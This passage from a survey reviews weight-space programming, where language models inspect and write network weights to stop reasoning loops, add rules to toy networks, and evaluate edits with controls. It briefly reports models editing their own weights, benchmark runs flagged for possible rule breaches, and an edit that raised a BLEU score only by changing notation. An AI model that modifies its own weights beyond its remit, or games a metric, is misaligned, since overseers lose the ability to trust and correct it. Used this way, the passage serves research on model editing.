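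The automatic direction did slightly worse than the one from Astra's hand-written texts. Wang and colleagues similarly found that short invented examples gave a better direction than the model's real output, and they consider the difference substantial. This is likely because each invented pair covers the same reasoning with and without repetition, so less of the difference between the averages reflects the subject matter.

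### How much of this is in the weights Astra chose?

An edit to 0.016% of a model can still change a large number of weights. Syed used gradient descent on the same model to test how precise a repair has to be. The training examples were the model's own correct answers with thinking off, rewritten as finished reasoning. He ranked the weights by the size of their gradients on this data and trained only the top-ranked ones. As a control, he trained the same number of randomly chosen weights. The table shows MATH-500 accuracy with a limit of 4,096 tokens, including correct answers that appear inside unfinished reasoning. The unedited model finished its reasoning in only one or two of 500 answers per run, so nearly all of its 15.4% accuracy comes from answers inside unfinished reasoning.

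| Weights trained | Chosen by gradient (%) | Random positions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.4 | 15.4 |
| 140 | 39.0 | – |
| 1,398 | 42.9 | 16.3 |
| 139,750 | 45.5 | 43.4 |

Location matters a great deal when an edit changes 1,398 weights, but almost any location works when it changes 139,750, slightly more than Astra changed. So the small percentage of weights Astra changed isn't evidence that it found the one place where the model stores the fault. Astra's random-direction control is still informative, because it wasn't trained to fit the task.

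Syed then found that most of the 1,398 weights belong to four columns, each of which multiplies an activation that hardly varies. One of these activations has a mean of −2.688 and a standard deviation of 0.067. If an activation is always close to $\mu$, changing its column by $\Delta$ adds nearly the same vector, $\mu\Delta$, at every token. The model's linear layers have no constant terms, so training apparently created one from an input that was already almost constant.

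To check this, Syed trained only those four columns, then removed the edit and added three fixed vectors to the model instead. On 96 problems, the unedited model scored 11.5%, compared with 42.7% with the edited weights and 45.8% with the fixed vectors. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (Wang, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had found something similar in fine-tuned models, where LoRA often amounted to adding one steering vector. The effect of a weight edit therefore doesn't necessarily depend on the input, although in principle it can.

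An edit can therefore stop loops without detecting them, but the two repairs leave the model behaving quite differently. Counting only finished and correct answers, Astra's edit scored 52.1% at the full 32,768-token limit, and the smaller gradient edit, which changed 1,398 weights, scored 45.7%. At 4,096 tokens, the scores were 6.7% and 39.5%. The median answer took 23,000 tokens with Astra's edit and fewer than 1,200 with the gradient edit. The model often still ran out of tokens with Astra's edit, while with the gradient edit it often stopped early with a wrong answer.

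Adding a larger gradient edit, at half strength, to Astra's edit raised the score to 62.2% and used about half as many tokens as Astra's edit alone. Syed suggests that Astra's edit improves how the model reasons and that the half-strength edit makes it stop once it is done. The score is about 10 points above the unedited model's best score without thinking, so long reasoning seems to help this model when it can finish. The model could have gained new skill, but a simpler explanation is that it now has enough time to use the skill it already had and then stops.

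### What Astra read and what it ran

Takehi and colleagues claim in their title that language models can "natively read & write" weights. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, objects that this combines two different techniques. In some experiments, Astra had no tools and received the weights as plain numbers, from networks with between 17,000 and 172,000 weights. For every real language model, it wrote Python programs, and for Qwen it could also run the model on up to 50 batches. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, makes the same distinction. He also got an open model on his own computer to do one of the tasks without tools.

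The evidence for reading a procedure from a network's weights is weaker than the evidence for repairing one. Astra correctly named the game for all four game-playing networks and the shape for all three image-generating networks. But Maier notes that the games' input channels had labels such as "agent" and "obstacles". If the weights for the agent lie along the bottom row, the agent is probably a paddle and the game is probably Breakout. Goedecke found that three lines of code turn these weights into a picture from which a person could guess most of the games.

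Maier rates one result from reading weights more highly. In three small language models, Astra identified all the attention heads that copy earlier text, with no false positives, though it used Python and a method that human researchers had published. However, Astra couldn't tell from weights alone which of two models was the flatterer.

Astra found Qwen's fault by watching it get stuck in loops, making contrasting examples, measuring a direction and testing changes, much as the researchers in earlier sections did by hand. This matters for rule editing because Astra did not find the fault by reading a rule in Qwen's weights.

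### The car that had to reverse

One repair did come from reading weights without tools. Takehi and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train a small network to drive a simulated car over a ramp. The car needed to back up first to make the jump. After about a billion training steps, it still drove straight at the slope and got stuck, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes in *GPT-6 Astra爆改Qwen大脑* (2026). It failed in all 256 test episodes.

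Astra received the network's 172,000 weights, a description of the scene and of the network's inputs and outputs, and a recording of one failure. In a single reply, it changed about 6,000 of the weights (3.5%). The edited network backed the car up, took the ramp and succeeded in all 1,024 test episodes.

This edit comes closer than the Qwen repair to adding an ability, because Qwen could already do the mathematics when it finished, while nothing suggests that this network had learned to reverse. The network could already operate the motors, so the edit only had to add the missing manoeuvre, which Astra worked out from the description. Astra did something similar when it wrote other game-playing networks from scratch.

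As Maier says, the result comes from one task and one edit. A car that always reversed first would also score perfectly on this task. Testing the edited network on a level where reversing is a mistake would show whether it had learned when to back up.

### Larger models have less to repair

In *Exploring Weight-Space Programming*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave Astra 16 attempts at editing two Qwen models, with 0.8 billion and 9 billion parameters, for seven kinds of test. Astra's best mathematics edit to the small model changed 1,023 weights in one column of the last layer's MLP and raised its MATH-500 score from 8.35% to 37.80%. Two other attempts at the same task each changed more than a million weights but raised the score by less, 27.30 and 5.00 points, so finding a good edit seems to involve some luck.

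The edits also transferred between subjects, which suggests a shared obstacle. The small model scored 1.38% on SciBench, a set of university science problems. Astra's edit for SciBench raised this to 18.49%, while its edit for mathematics raised it to 21.48%. The mathematics edit's higher score is easier to explain if both edits mainly helped the model to finish than if one added scientific knowledge and the other mathematical skill.

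The 9B model gained much less. It already scored 97.70% on MATH-500, and the best mathematics edit lowered that by 0.35 points, even though it raised the score on the practice problems by 29.69 points. Its IFEval score rose from 89.30% to 91.14%, or about five more prompts out of 271. On SciCode, a coding test, it went from 1.54% to 3.08%, or one more problem out of 65. Changes that small could easily be due to chance. The gain on SciBench, from 72.46% to 75.49%, is somewhat more promising, but it could come from better reasoning or from fewer unfinished answers.

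Across both models, Astra kept the original weights in six of the 16 attempts because it couldn't confirm that an edit helped. This was sensible, and it also suggests that a model without an obvious fault is hard to improve by editing its weights.

### Models that edit themselves

In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let Qwen3.5 models of four sizes edit their own weights. Each model had practice problems and 20 forward passes, but no access to gradients. The 2B model made no edit, the 4B model tried several and withdrew them all, and the 9B model submitted one that cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

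The 27B model did better. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 new mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. On one of these problems, the unedited model repeated a single sentence 549 times and never answered. Fewer answers ran out of tokens after the edit, so the edit again seems to have removed an obstacle to finishing an answer.

The model also had help finding it. Before each session, the researchers' software reported how many answers ran out of tokens or ended in repetition. It also supplied a function to compute $W - \alpha u u^T W$, the same formula Astra had used on the smaller model. The 27B model still had to choose the direction, layers and strength, and to test the result, which the smaller models failed to do.

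Fan and colleagues emphasise that accuracy rose and never fell over eight consecutive sessions. But in five of the eight, the model withdrew its edit and nothing changed. Each session also began from the original weights, so a better edit replaced an earlier one instead of building on it. This falls short of continual self-improvement, though it shows that the editor doesn't have to be stronger than the model it edits.

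In a second experiment, the 27B model repaired a damaged copy of itself. The researchers overwrote eight rows of one MLP output matrix with noise about 200 times the usual size of the weights, which left the copy able to solve almost no problems. The only information the model had was that some values were wrong. It found the damaged matrix and wrote new values, which raised the copy's mathematics score from 0.0% to 33.0%. The copy also regained 83% of the original accuracy on image tasks, which were not used in the repair.

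Locating the damage was a diagnostic success, but numbers 200 times too large are not hard to see once one looks in the right matrix. Each row writes to only one entry of the residual stream, so even setting all eight damaged rows to zero would stop the noise. The rest of the network was unharmed and still contained the procedures for reading images and solving problems, and the repair let them work again.

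### Finishing a calculation or correcting it

A final score can't show whether a model calculates better or merely submits what it has calculated. In *Weight-Space Programming Changes How an LLM Uses Python for Computational Biology*, Sato (2026) separated the two by letting the model run Python and saving every program and output. Claude Opus 5.5 made four edited versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B. Each edited version answered 50 new biology problems three times alongside the original model, for a total of 600 pairs of responses.

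The edits raised the number of correct final answers from 64 to 100, counting those with the right value in the wrong format. Unfinished responses fell from 507 to 347, but finished responses without a correct answer rose from 29 to 153, so most of the additional finished responses were wrong.

In 64 pairs, only the edited model was correct. In 36 of these, the original model had computed the right value in Python but never submitted it properly. On one problem about the speed of an enzyme, the original model found the correct rate of 3 per second but kept recalculating until it had used all 12 of its allowed Python calls. The edited model computed the same value and submitted it after three calls.

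In 13 other pairs, the edited model's program corrected an error in the original's. One problem asked for the entropy of a DNA sequence, which measures how evenly it uses the four letters. The formula is $-\sum p \log_2 p$, where $p$ is each letter's share of the sequence. The original model used raw counts instead of shares and got −46.4, the value that five of each letter would give. The edited model first divided each count by the sequence's length, so each share was ¼, and got the right answer, 2 bits.

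This is the best evidence from the language-model experiments that an edit changed a calculation, but it is weak evidence that the edit improved the procedure. Changing the weights changes the text the model generates, and some of the new programs will be right by luck. The edited models also got 28 answers wrong that the original had got right. A fairer measure would count the calculations that the edits broke as well as the 13 they corrected.

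The edited models' calculations were clearly worse on one problem, which asked for the temperature at which two strands of DNA separate. Sato compared 100 pairs of responses to it. The original model computed the correct value in Python 60 times but never submitted it. The edited models computed it 22 times, but submitted a correct answer 18 times.

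## Can a new rule be written into a trained network without training it?

Astra's edits to Qwen mostly let the model finish work it could already do. Giving a network a rule it has never followed is harder. In November 2026, several groups tried this with *weight-space programming*, Takehi and colleagues' term for having a language model inspect and write another network's weights without gradient training. The clearest successes so far are in small networks, and the one that needed the smallest edit connected a new word to a rule the network already had.

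### A new verb in a toy language

In SCAN's toy command language, "walk twice" becomes WALK WALK, and "look around left" becomes a left turn followed by a LOOK, repeated four times. The four-layer transformer in *WeightCode* had learned "jump" only as a command on its own. Before the edit, it got every command like "jump twice" wrong, although anyone who understands "walk twice" can work out "jump twice".

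The researchers gave Claude Opus 5.5 the network, SCAN's grammar, 64 commands from the old training data and the one example of "jump". Claude wrote a program to compute new weights without using gradients. Claude could check up to eight versions on other commands, and the researchers ruled out any version that made the network fail on more than 5 of 1,000 old commands.

The final edit sets 257 weights. The input vector for "jump" accounts for 128 of them and is now the average of the vectors for "walk", "look" and "run". Another 128 form the new output row, which scores how well the network's final vector fits the action JUMP. The last weight is a constant added to that score.

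A simplified example shows why this can be enough. Suppose the final vector is (3, 0, 0) where the answer should be WALK, (0, 3, 0) for LOOK and (0, 0, 3) for RUN, and each action's score is its entry in that vector. If the input for "jump" is the average of the inputs for the three verbs, the final vector where the answer should be JUMP might be (1, 1, 1), a three-way tie. Giving JUMP the row (1, 1, 1) and the constant −1 makes its score the sum of the entries minus 1. JUMP then scores 2 on (1, 1, 1) and beats the other actions, which score 1. Where the answer should be WALK, JUMP also scores 2 but loses to WALK's 3. The same holds for LOOK and RUN, so the old commands keep their answers.

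The real network behaved much like this. With only the new input vector, it wrote WALK, LOOK or RUN wherever JUMP belonged and got no command right. With only the output row, it got 26.9% right, and with both changes it got 99.8% right. Neither change altered the layers in between, which handle words such as "twice", so the edit added a verb to a network that already had the rule for combining verbs.

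A similar edit might teach a language model a new symbol for multiplication. If ⊗ had the same vector as ×, the model would presumably multiply first in 3 + 4 ⊗ 5. But this edit would not make the model add first, because it does not change the order of operations.

### A new combination and a new action

The researchers tried two harder cases. One is another SCAN test, in which the training data contain "around left" but never "around right", although "right" appears in other commands. The other is BabyAI, a simulated grid of rooms and objects in which an agent follows written instructions. The network had learned to go to a named object, and Claude had to use eight demonstrations to make it pick the object up. The table gives success rates in percent.

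| New behaviour | Before | After the edit | Weights changed | Change on old tasks (points) | Fine-tuning comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Jump" in longer commands | 0.0 | 99.8 | 257 | 0.0 | 99.6 |
| "Around right" | 17.6 | 89.6 | 25,056 | −0.3 | 100.0 |
| Picking up an object | 0.0 | 98.4 | 21,482 | +0.4 | 1.1 |

For "around right", Claude found the direction that separates "right" from "left" in the network's vectors, and changed what the attention heads in three layers pass along that direction. This account is based on Claude's program and Claude's stated reasoning. The researchers tested the parts of the "jump" edit separately, but did not do so for this one.

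Fine-tuning on only the examples that Claude received gained at most 1.2 points on "jump" and 2.6 on "around right", after subtracting losses on old commands. The fine-tuning figures of 99.6% and 100.0% come from a network trained on many commands that the researchers generated from the grammar. Some of those commands also appear in the test, which inflates the result. Even so, anyone who has a complete grammar can turn it into training data, and training then works at least as well as the edit. The edit's advantage on "jump" is that it changes far fewer weights. Fine-tuning changed 152,718, about 594 times as many.

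For the pickup action, Claude copied the vectors for "go" and "to" into "pick" and "up", so that the agent would walk to the object as before. It then turned unused neurons into a detector that triggers the pickup action when the agent faces an object of the right colour and type. A second detector stops the agent from pushing into an object in its way. The agent succeeded 98.9% of the time with objects whose colour and type never appeared in the demonstrations.

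The researchers then wrote these three parts out as an ordinary rule, outside the network. In all 2,000 test episodes, the rule correctly predicted whether the edited agent would succeed. Correct predictions for every episode are much stronger evidence about what an edit does than an accuracy score.

The comparison figure of 1.1% comes from training the network to imitate the same eight demonstrations. Imitation used less information than Claude did, because Claude also knows what "pick up" means in English. The limit on damage to the old task was also strict, and no version trained by full imitation stayed within it, even with as many as 256 demonstrations.

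### A new operation that stands alone

*WeightCode* also includes a case where the network had no suitable rule to reuse. A small transformer had learned eight operations on sequences of symbols, and Claude had to add a ninth, which swaps each symbol for another according to a fixed table. Claude turned 16 little-used neurons into a lookup table and used one attention head to switch it on. The network was then 100% accurate at the new operation on sequences of 4 to 8 symbols and 92.75% accurate on longer ones. The edit did not harm the old operations.

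But when a problem combined the new operation with an old one, the network was right only 5.95% of the time. Fine-tuning on examples generated from the same table reached 100% accuracy, including on the combinations, and lowered accuracy on the old operations by 0.22 points.

This was a single attempt, but it bears directly on rule editing. "Multiply before adding" specifies only how two operations combine, so an edit that installs an operation in isolation, as this one did, would be of little use for changing that rule.

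### Copying the edit or rerunning the program

Two networks with the same design can learn the same skill but store it in different neurons if their training began from different random weights. A list of weight changes that works in one may therefore do nothing in the other. *WeightCode* tested this on small image classifiers, not on the SCAN or BabyAI networks.

One classifier recognised about 36% of very noisy images, and Claude's program raised this by 33 points. The program measures how noise shifts the network's internal vectors, then rewrites a few nearly idle neurons as gates that subtract the shift. The first gate opened on 99.5% of noisy image patches and 0.5% of clean ones. Forcing the gates to stay open lowered accuracy on clean images by 5 points. The best fine-tuning method under the same limits gained 23 points after subtracting its losses on clean images. Full fine-tuning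 needed 4,096 labelled noisy images instead of 64 to match the program.

Copying the changed weights into five classifiers with different starting weights gained nothing. Rerunning the program that made the changes gained 28 to 31 points on each classifier, because it measured each network separately and chose new neurons. Across ten such programs, reruns kept between 83% and 110% of the original gain on average. Copying worked well only between networks that had started from the same pretrained weights.

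If this holds for language models, an edit to the order of operations in Llama could not simply be copied into Qwen, but the method for finding the edit might work on both. Rerunning a program on an already edited network can overwrite the earlier edit. One program for low-contrast images searched for idle neurons, selected the two that held the noise gate, and overwrote them. New programs that Claude wrote for the edited network avoided those neurons.

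### Networks compiled from rules

People were turning rules into network weights long before language models could do so. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) cites a 1994 system that translated logical rules into a network's structure and starting weights. *Tracr* (2023) describes a compiler that turns readable code into transformer weights, mainly to give researchers a model whose workings they fully know. Its developers think they will probably never compile a full language model this way.

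*ALTA* (2024), a later compiler, can produce a transformer that solves all of SCAN. It writes the whole grammar into the weights, and the longest commands need up to 512 layers. Claude's edit needed only 257 weights because the trained network already contained nearly everything else.

Language models can now do some of this compiling without a formal rule language. Takehi and colleagues reported that Astra wrote small game-playing networks from scratch that beat networks trained for 100 million steps. Their games, such as Breakout, are well known, so Astra may have recalled strategies for them. Lehmann instead used 20 unpublished games. Each model read a game's source code and had to produce a player for levels it had not seen. The table gives the range for the four strongest models, with up to three rounds of feedback.

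| What the model wrote | New levels solved (%) |
|---|---|
| Weights for a fixed network | 33–56 |
| A network of its own design | 68–90 |
| A Python program | 97–100 |

When the fixed network was trained on the levels shown to the models, it solved at most 11% of the new levels. The written networks did better mainly because the models could read the rules and the trained networks could not. The written networks also lost much less performance when a familiar level appeared in a new style. Astra's network lost 1 point, while a network trained to imitate a perfect player lost 79.

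Lehmann concludes that the models had written programs in network form. In the networks they designed themselves, 93% of the weights were exactly zero, and 90% of the rest were small integers or powers of two. The weights encode logical steps, such as computing "A and B" by multiplying two numbers that are each 0 or 1. Python programs with similar limits on loops and computation solved 91% of the new levels, compared with 79% for the networks, so the network format seems to have hurt performance. Lehmann acknowledges that the experiment's rules, which banned fitting and searching, encouraged this kind of network.

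The written weights were also fragile. Random changes of about one part in ten million cut the success rate of a sample of the fixed networks from 51% to 31%. The first stage of further reinforcement learning cut it to 4%. When Lehmann asked for sturdier weights, two of three models produced networks that tolerated about 10,000 times more noise, but further training still removed most of their success. A developer who wrote a rule into a model and then kept training it might therefore lose the rule. A few changed weights in a trained network may be sturdier than a network written entirely by hand, but that would need testing.

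### Writing examples into a language model

Skianis and Likas (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models*, tried the method on real language models. The six tasks were opposites, capital cities, past tense, English-to-French translation, doubling a number and adding 7. Qwen2.5-0.5B does these fairly well with 16 examples in its prompt but almost always fails without them. Four editors received the 16 examples and the weights, and had to make the model do each task without examples in the prompt. They could run the model 50 times but could not use gradients.

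| Method | Accuracy (%) | Weights changed (median) | Accuracy with another wording (%) | Loss on the other tasks (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 examples in the prompt | 89.3 | 0 | 89.1 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 88.5 | 8,512 | 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4 | 4.4 million | 31.1 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 93.0 | 374,080 | 16.0 | 12.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6 | 545,664 | 12.8 | 7.3 |
| LoRA | 87.9 | 22 million | 59.6 | 12.6 |
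| Full fine-tuning | 86.5 | 494 million | 56.0 | 11.1 |

The editors scored slightly higher than fine-tuning, but none of the differences was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. These scores also cover only finished runs. If unfinished runs are counted as the editor left them, Opus 5.5's score falls to 80.5%. Some editors also made up extra examples from their own knowledge. When Skianis and Likas forbade this, Gemini scored 85.8% and Astra 81.0%, against 86.5% to 88.2% for four fine-tuning methods. Some of the editors' success therefore came from already knowing the tasks.

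In most runs, the editor measured how the examples shift the model's activations and wrote that shift, a task vector $v$, into the weights. The neatest versions used single MLP neurons. A neuron in this model multiplies two readings of its input $x$, one of which first passes through the function $\text{silu}(y) = y/(1+e^{-y})$. The editor made both readings equal to $\alpha\,k \cdot x$, where $k$ is a direction that signals the prompt's format, and scaled the output so that the neuron adds

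$$\frac{\text{silu}(\alpha\,k\cdot x)}{\text{silu}(\alpha)}\,(k\cdot x)\,v.$$

When $k \cdot x = 1$, the neuron's output is exactly $v$. With $\alpha = 5$ and $k \cdot x = 0.1$, the output is about $0.006v$, so the neuron has almost no effect on ordinary text.

The gate responds more to the prompt's layout than to the task. The strongest of these neurons had a median activation of 6.1 on their own task and 4.0 on the other five, and typically did not respond to ordinary text. This probably explains both failures in the table, because the gate stays closed when the wording changes and opens for other tasks in the same format. The usual check for damage measures how well the model predicts ordinary text, so it would miss this interference.

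Telling Astra that its edit had to work with four wordings raised accuracy on the question-and-answer format from 12.8% to 84.7%. On five wordings Astra had not seen, accuracy was only 20.9%, compared with 79.9% when examples were given in the prompt instead of an edit. Fine-tuned models did about as badly, at 17% to 30%, so the problem isn't limited to hand-written weights.

For most of these tasks, the edit replaced the prompt and left the model's procedure unchanged. The same was true when an edit made Qwen2.5-1.5B reason step by step without being asked. Its score on school word problems rose from 40.8% to 59.1%, almost exactly its score when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning.

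A few edits went further by adding a new calculation. To make Qwen2.5-7B count the letters in a word, Gemini worked out the length of every token from its spelling, stored the lengths in the model's input vectors, and had an attention head add them up. The edited model was 100% accurate, compared with 85.7% for the unedited model with 16 examples. Accuracy at naming a word's last letter was 99.3%, compared with 68.5%. These results are probably the best evidence that an editor can write a new procedure into a language model.

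Such edits sometimes had severe side effects. The letter-counting edit changed about 7 billion weights, most of the model. On the 14-billion-parameter model, Gemini's letter-counting edit scored only 16%. Its edit for last letters scored 99% but ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text, raising perplexity from 4.8 to over 10,000.

The most extreme case was an edit that made the 0.5-billion-parameter model add 7. In this version of the experiment, Gemini had a description of the task and a list of numbers without answers. The edit generalized almost perfectly, as the edited model was right on all 30 numbers that Gemini had not seen. But it had almost no locality, and the model's perplexity rose from 17 to 752,686.

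### Why a large model is harder to program

The SCAN network does one job, its grammar fits on a page, and "jump" had an input vector and an output row that nothing else used. A thousand old commands were a good sample of everything the network could do. In a language model, the same neurons serve many purposes, and no list covers all the behaviour that an edit should preserve. An edit may also have to replace a rule the model already follows, such as multiplying before adding, and none of these studies did that in a language model.

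An editor also needs to know whether a skill is missing or only blocked. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested this by mixing difficult repairs with impossible ones, which would require knowledge the model never had. Three Claude models scored between 0.485 and 0.500 out of 1 on these tasks, about chance level, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.260. Opus 5.5 scored 0.829 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.863 on writing small networks from scratch. No editor came close to matching a gradient-trained repair of a language model.

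This seems to conflict with the results of Skianis and Likas, but the tests differ. Marasini and colleagues limited trial and error much more strictly, and many of their tasks were repairs rather than word tasks that the model could already do with examples. They also scored any run zero if their software flagged a possible breach of the rules, so the true scores may be higher.

Another approach is to train a separate model to write the new rule as weights. In *Program-as-Weights*, Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter compiler on 10 million examples. The compiler turns a plain-language description of a task, such as flagging important lines in a log, into a small set of extra weights for a frozen 0.6-billion-parameter model. With these weights, the small model matched a 32-billion-parameter model that received the task as a prompt. New tasks need no further training,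 and the original weights don't change, so removing the extra weights restores the old model. A lasting change to the order of operations would lack that safeguard, because the new rule would apply whenever the model did arithmetic.

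## How can one tell that an edit changed the rule and nothing else?

Gemini's edit for adding 7 gave the right answer for every new number but ruined the model's ability to predict ordinary text. A good edit therefore needs more than a high score on the target task. Suppose a model rounds halves up, so 2.5 becomes 3, and someone edits it to round halves down, so 2.5 becomes 2. Numbers that don't end in .5 should still round as before.

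The table lists eight tests, roughly from weakest to strongest. For each test, the last column describes a faulty edit that could pass every test above but fail this one.

| Test | Example | Intended result | Faulty edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited example | Round 2.5 to the nearest whole number | 2 | Is too weak to change the answer |
| Paraphrase | Give 2.5 to the nearest integer | 2 | Works only with the original wording |
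| Unseen case | Round 7.5 | 7 | Attaches the answer 2 to the number 2.5 |
| Combination | Work out 15 ÷ 2, then round | 7 | Responds only to ".5" in the prompt |
| Stating the rule | Which way do halves round? | Down | Changes the calculation but not the explanation |
| Cases outside the rule | Round 7.6 | 8 | Drops everything after the decimal point |
| Unrelated abilities | Translate a sentence | Same as before | Damages neurons that also handle language |
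| Long output | Round 60 halves on an invoice | All round down | Loses its effect after a few lines |

Not every unseen case can show whether the model now rounds halves down or has just switched to another convention it already knew. Some software, including Python's built-in rounding function, rounds halves to the nearest even number, which also gives 2 for 2.5 and 6 for 6.5. A better test is 7.5, which becomes 8 under that convention but 7 if the model rounds halves down.

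The tests should include cases just outside the rule. Suppose an edit meant to change how a model rounds halves instead makes it drop everything after the decimal point. The model will probably still name the capital of France correctly, but it will round 7.6 incorrectly. A harder case is a school trip that fills two and a half buses, since the school needs three buses whatever the convention for halves.

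A model that reasons in writing may state the old rule, that halves round up, even when nobody asks for it, and then follow it. This would undo an edit that works on short answers. Longer outputs also make at least one error more likely. If the edited model rounds each half correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 60 halves right only 55% of the time.

### Edited facts inside instructions

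In *SCEDIT*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025) tested whether edited facts carry over into longer text. If an edit changes the Panamera's manufacturer from Porsche to Ford, instructions for booking a maintenance service should mention Ford. GPT-4 wrote instructions based on the old fact, and the researchers cut them off just before the word "Porsche". They checked whether the edited model preferred "Ford" as the next word. Success was on average 27% lower than on ordinary paraphrases. Some of that drop may come from the test itself, because GPT-4 wrote the opening steps for a Porsche.

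GPT-4 also rated full instructions that the edited Llama 3 8B wrote by itself. The last column gives GPT-4's rating, out of 7, for how well they fit the new fact.

| Method | New fact preferred, direct prompt (%) | New fact preferred, in instructions (%) | Neighbouring facts kept (%) | Full text fits new fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7 | 9 | 93 | 2.48 |
| Fine-tuning | 100 | 99 | 8 | 2.97 |
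| ROME | 100 | 90 | 76 | 4.32 |
| MEMIT | 99 | 59 | 92 | 3.67 |
| New fact in the prompt | 92 | 77 | 56 | 4.35 |

Fine-tuning did best on both next-word tests, but the text it produced was barely usable because the model overemphasized the new name. ROME produced much better instructions, though they still scored far below the maximum. Li and colleagues found only a weak correlation between next-word preference inside the instructions and the rating of the full text, so measuring that preference is a poor substitute for reading the output.

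### Controls

An edit that passes these tests may still work for a different reason than its maker thinks. In *Scalpel and Brush*, Koltcov, Ignatenko and colleagues (2026) ran most of the controls that can reveal this. They had a DeepSeek agent edit Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct to raise its BLEU score on differential equations. BLEU measures how closely an answer's text matches a reference answer. On new second-order equations, three separate edits raised the score by 24% to 32%.

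The researchers then substituted each solution back into its equation. The edited models were right 76% to 83% of the time, compared with 81% for the original. The edits had changed the notation, for example by putting subscripts in braces as the references do, but the models solved equations no better than before. A rounding edit could gain marks in the same way if the marking program accepted only "7" and the model used to write "7.0".

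Random edits of the same size test whether an effect depends on the particular change or would follow from almost any disturbance. Here, random edits to the same layers changed BLEU by less than 0.009, while the agent's edits raised it by 0.09 to 0.13 on the same second-order equations. The agent's choice of direction clearly mattered, although its edits improved only the notation.

Some controls need to isolate a specific effect, such as getting the model to give a valid answer. In a second task, the model had to choose one of seven emotions for a short text, but it named one of the seven only 39% of the time. An edit that only made it always name one raised accuracy from 8% to 17%, close to the 14% expected from guessing. The full edits reached 39% to 45%, so most of their gain came from better choices.

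Testing an edit at several strengths can expose damage that is hard to see at the strength the editor chose. Koltcov and colleagues scaled one of the equation edits by different amounts and tested each version on 50 second-order equations.

| Strength | BLEU | Correct solutions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.461 | 88 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 86 |
| 0.75 | 0.594 | 78 |
| 1 | 0.590 | 80 |
| 1.25 | 0.578 | 64 |
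| 1.5 | 0.542 | 40 |

At a strength of 1.5, the edited model still scored higher on BLEU than the original but solved fewer than half as many equations. BLEU jumped between strengths of 0.5 and 0.75 because the model always wrote its most probable token, so a weak edit could make the new notation more likely without changing the answer.

Paired runs give the original and edited models the same problems. Suppose an edit raises the number of right answers out of 100 from 60 to 65. If it corrected five answers and broke none, chance alone would produce a gap at least that lopsided about 6% of the time. If it corrected 25 and broke 20, that figure rises to about 55%, and the edit has changed at least 45 answers even though the score rose by only five. Both models should also run on the same machine. When Koltcov and colleagues moved the unedited model to another computer with different software,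 only 70 of its 150 answers stayed exactly the same.

Scores on the problems used to choose an edit are usually too high, because an editor keeps whichever version happened to do best on them. The agent's eight final edits to the equation model all met their targets on the practice problems used to choose them, but three failed on a new set. Those three had passed by a margin smaller than one problem's share of the score.

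Finally, an edit should beat simpler alternatives. For rounding, the obvious alternative is to write "round halves down" in the prompt. For an edit that stops repetition, it could be a change to how the software picks each word, known as decoding, such as penalising words the model has just used. Koltcov and colleagues prompted the model to use the references' notation and it didn't, so the edit achieved something that this prompt could not. For emotions, a standard regression written into weights that the agent had chosen was about as accurate as the agent's own edits, so the agent contributed mainly by finding where to intervene.

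### Scoring gains and damage together

WeightBench, the benchmark of Marasini and colleagues, combines several of these measures in one score:

$$S = G\,e^{-2.23D}\,(1-0.1u)\,(1-0.1c).$$

$G$ is the share of the possible improvement that the edit achieved, and $D$ is the drop on a test of other abilities, such as the general-knowledge exam MMLU. $u$ is the size of the edit and $c$ is the computation used, each as a fraction of its limit. If $G$ is 0.6, $D$ is 0.1, and $u$ and $c$ are both 0.5, the score is 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.43.

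A large edit loses at most 10% of its score for its size, which seems reasonable because size is a poor guide to damage. But a single score can hide damage to other abilities. Ignoring the small penalties for size and computation, an edit that achieves the full gain but loses 30 points elsewhere scores 0.51, slightly more than a harmless edit that achieves half the gain. MMLU would also be unlikely to reveal that a model now rounds 7.6 to 7. On the 13 repair tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 0.404, and Marasini and colleagues conclude that the agents largely failed to make targeted repairs without harming other abilities.

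In *Training Vision Models for LLM-Driven Weight-Space Programming*, Ropinski and Kranz (2026) score an edit by subtracting its side effects from its success. Five language models edited image classifiers, for example to move a species of bird into another class. The language models could test their edits on a few images whose classification should change and 64 whose classification should not. Ropinski and Kranz then scored the edits on new images. On ordinary classifiers, GPT-6 Astra averaged 0.63 and Opus 5.5 averaged 0.60. Training the classifiers beforehand on simulated edits raised these scores to 0.74 and 0.72.

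Even so, edits by these two models left overall accuracy 3 to 4 points lower. Results also varied a lot across repeated edits to the same network, with a standard deviation of 0.17, so one successful run is weak evidence for a method. An average can change little even when an edit does severe damage in one area. If an edit ruined one of 100 equally common kinds of image, the score would fall by only about 0.01.

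*Weight-space programming and mechanistic interpretability for model editing in particle physics* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and Petersen, 2026) comes closest to applying the full set of tests. It studies OmniLearned, a model that classifies jets, which are sprays of particles from collisions. Adding one very low-energy photon to a jet should hardly change the model's answer, but adding one with 0.1% of the jet's momentum cut the share of W-boson jets that the model accepted from 80% to 54%. The model had been trained on datasets with different energy cut-offs, and had learned to associate the faint photon with jets from another dataset.

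The researchers compared several repairs. They also trained a new predictor of jet mass on each model's internal vectors and measured how far a faint photon shifted that predictor's output.

| Repair | W jets accepted with the photon (%) | Response to real changes (original = 1) | Shift in predicted mass (GeV) | Parameters changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 1.00 | 10.6 | 0 |
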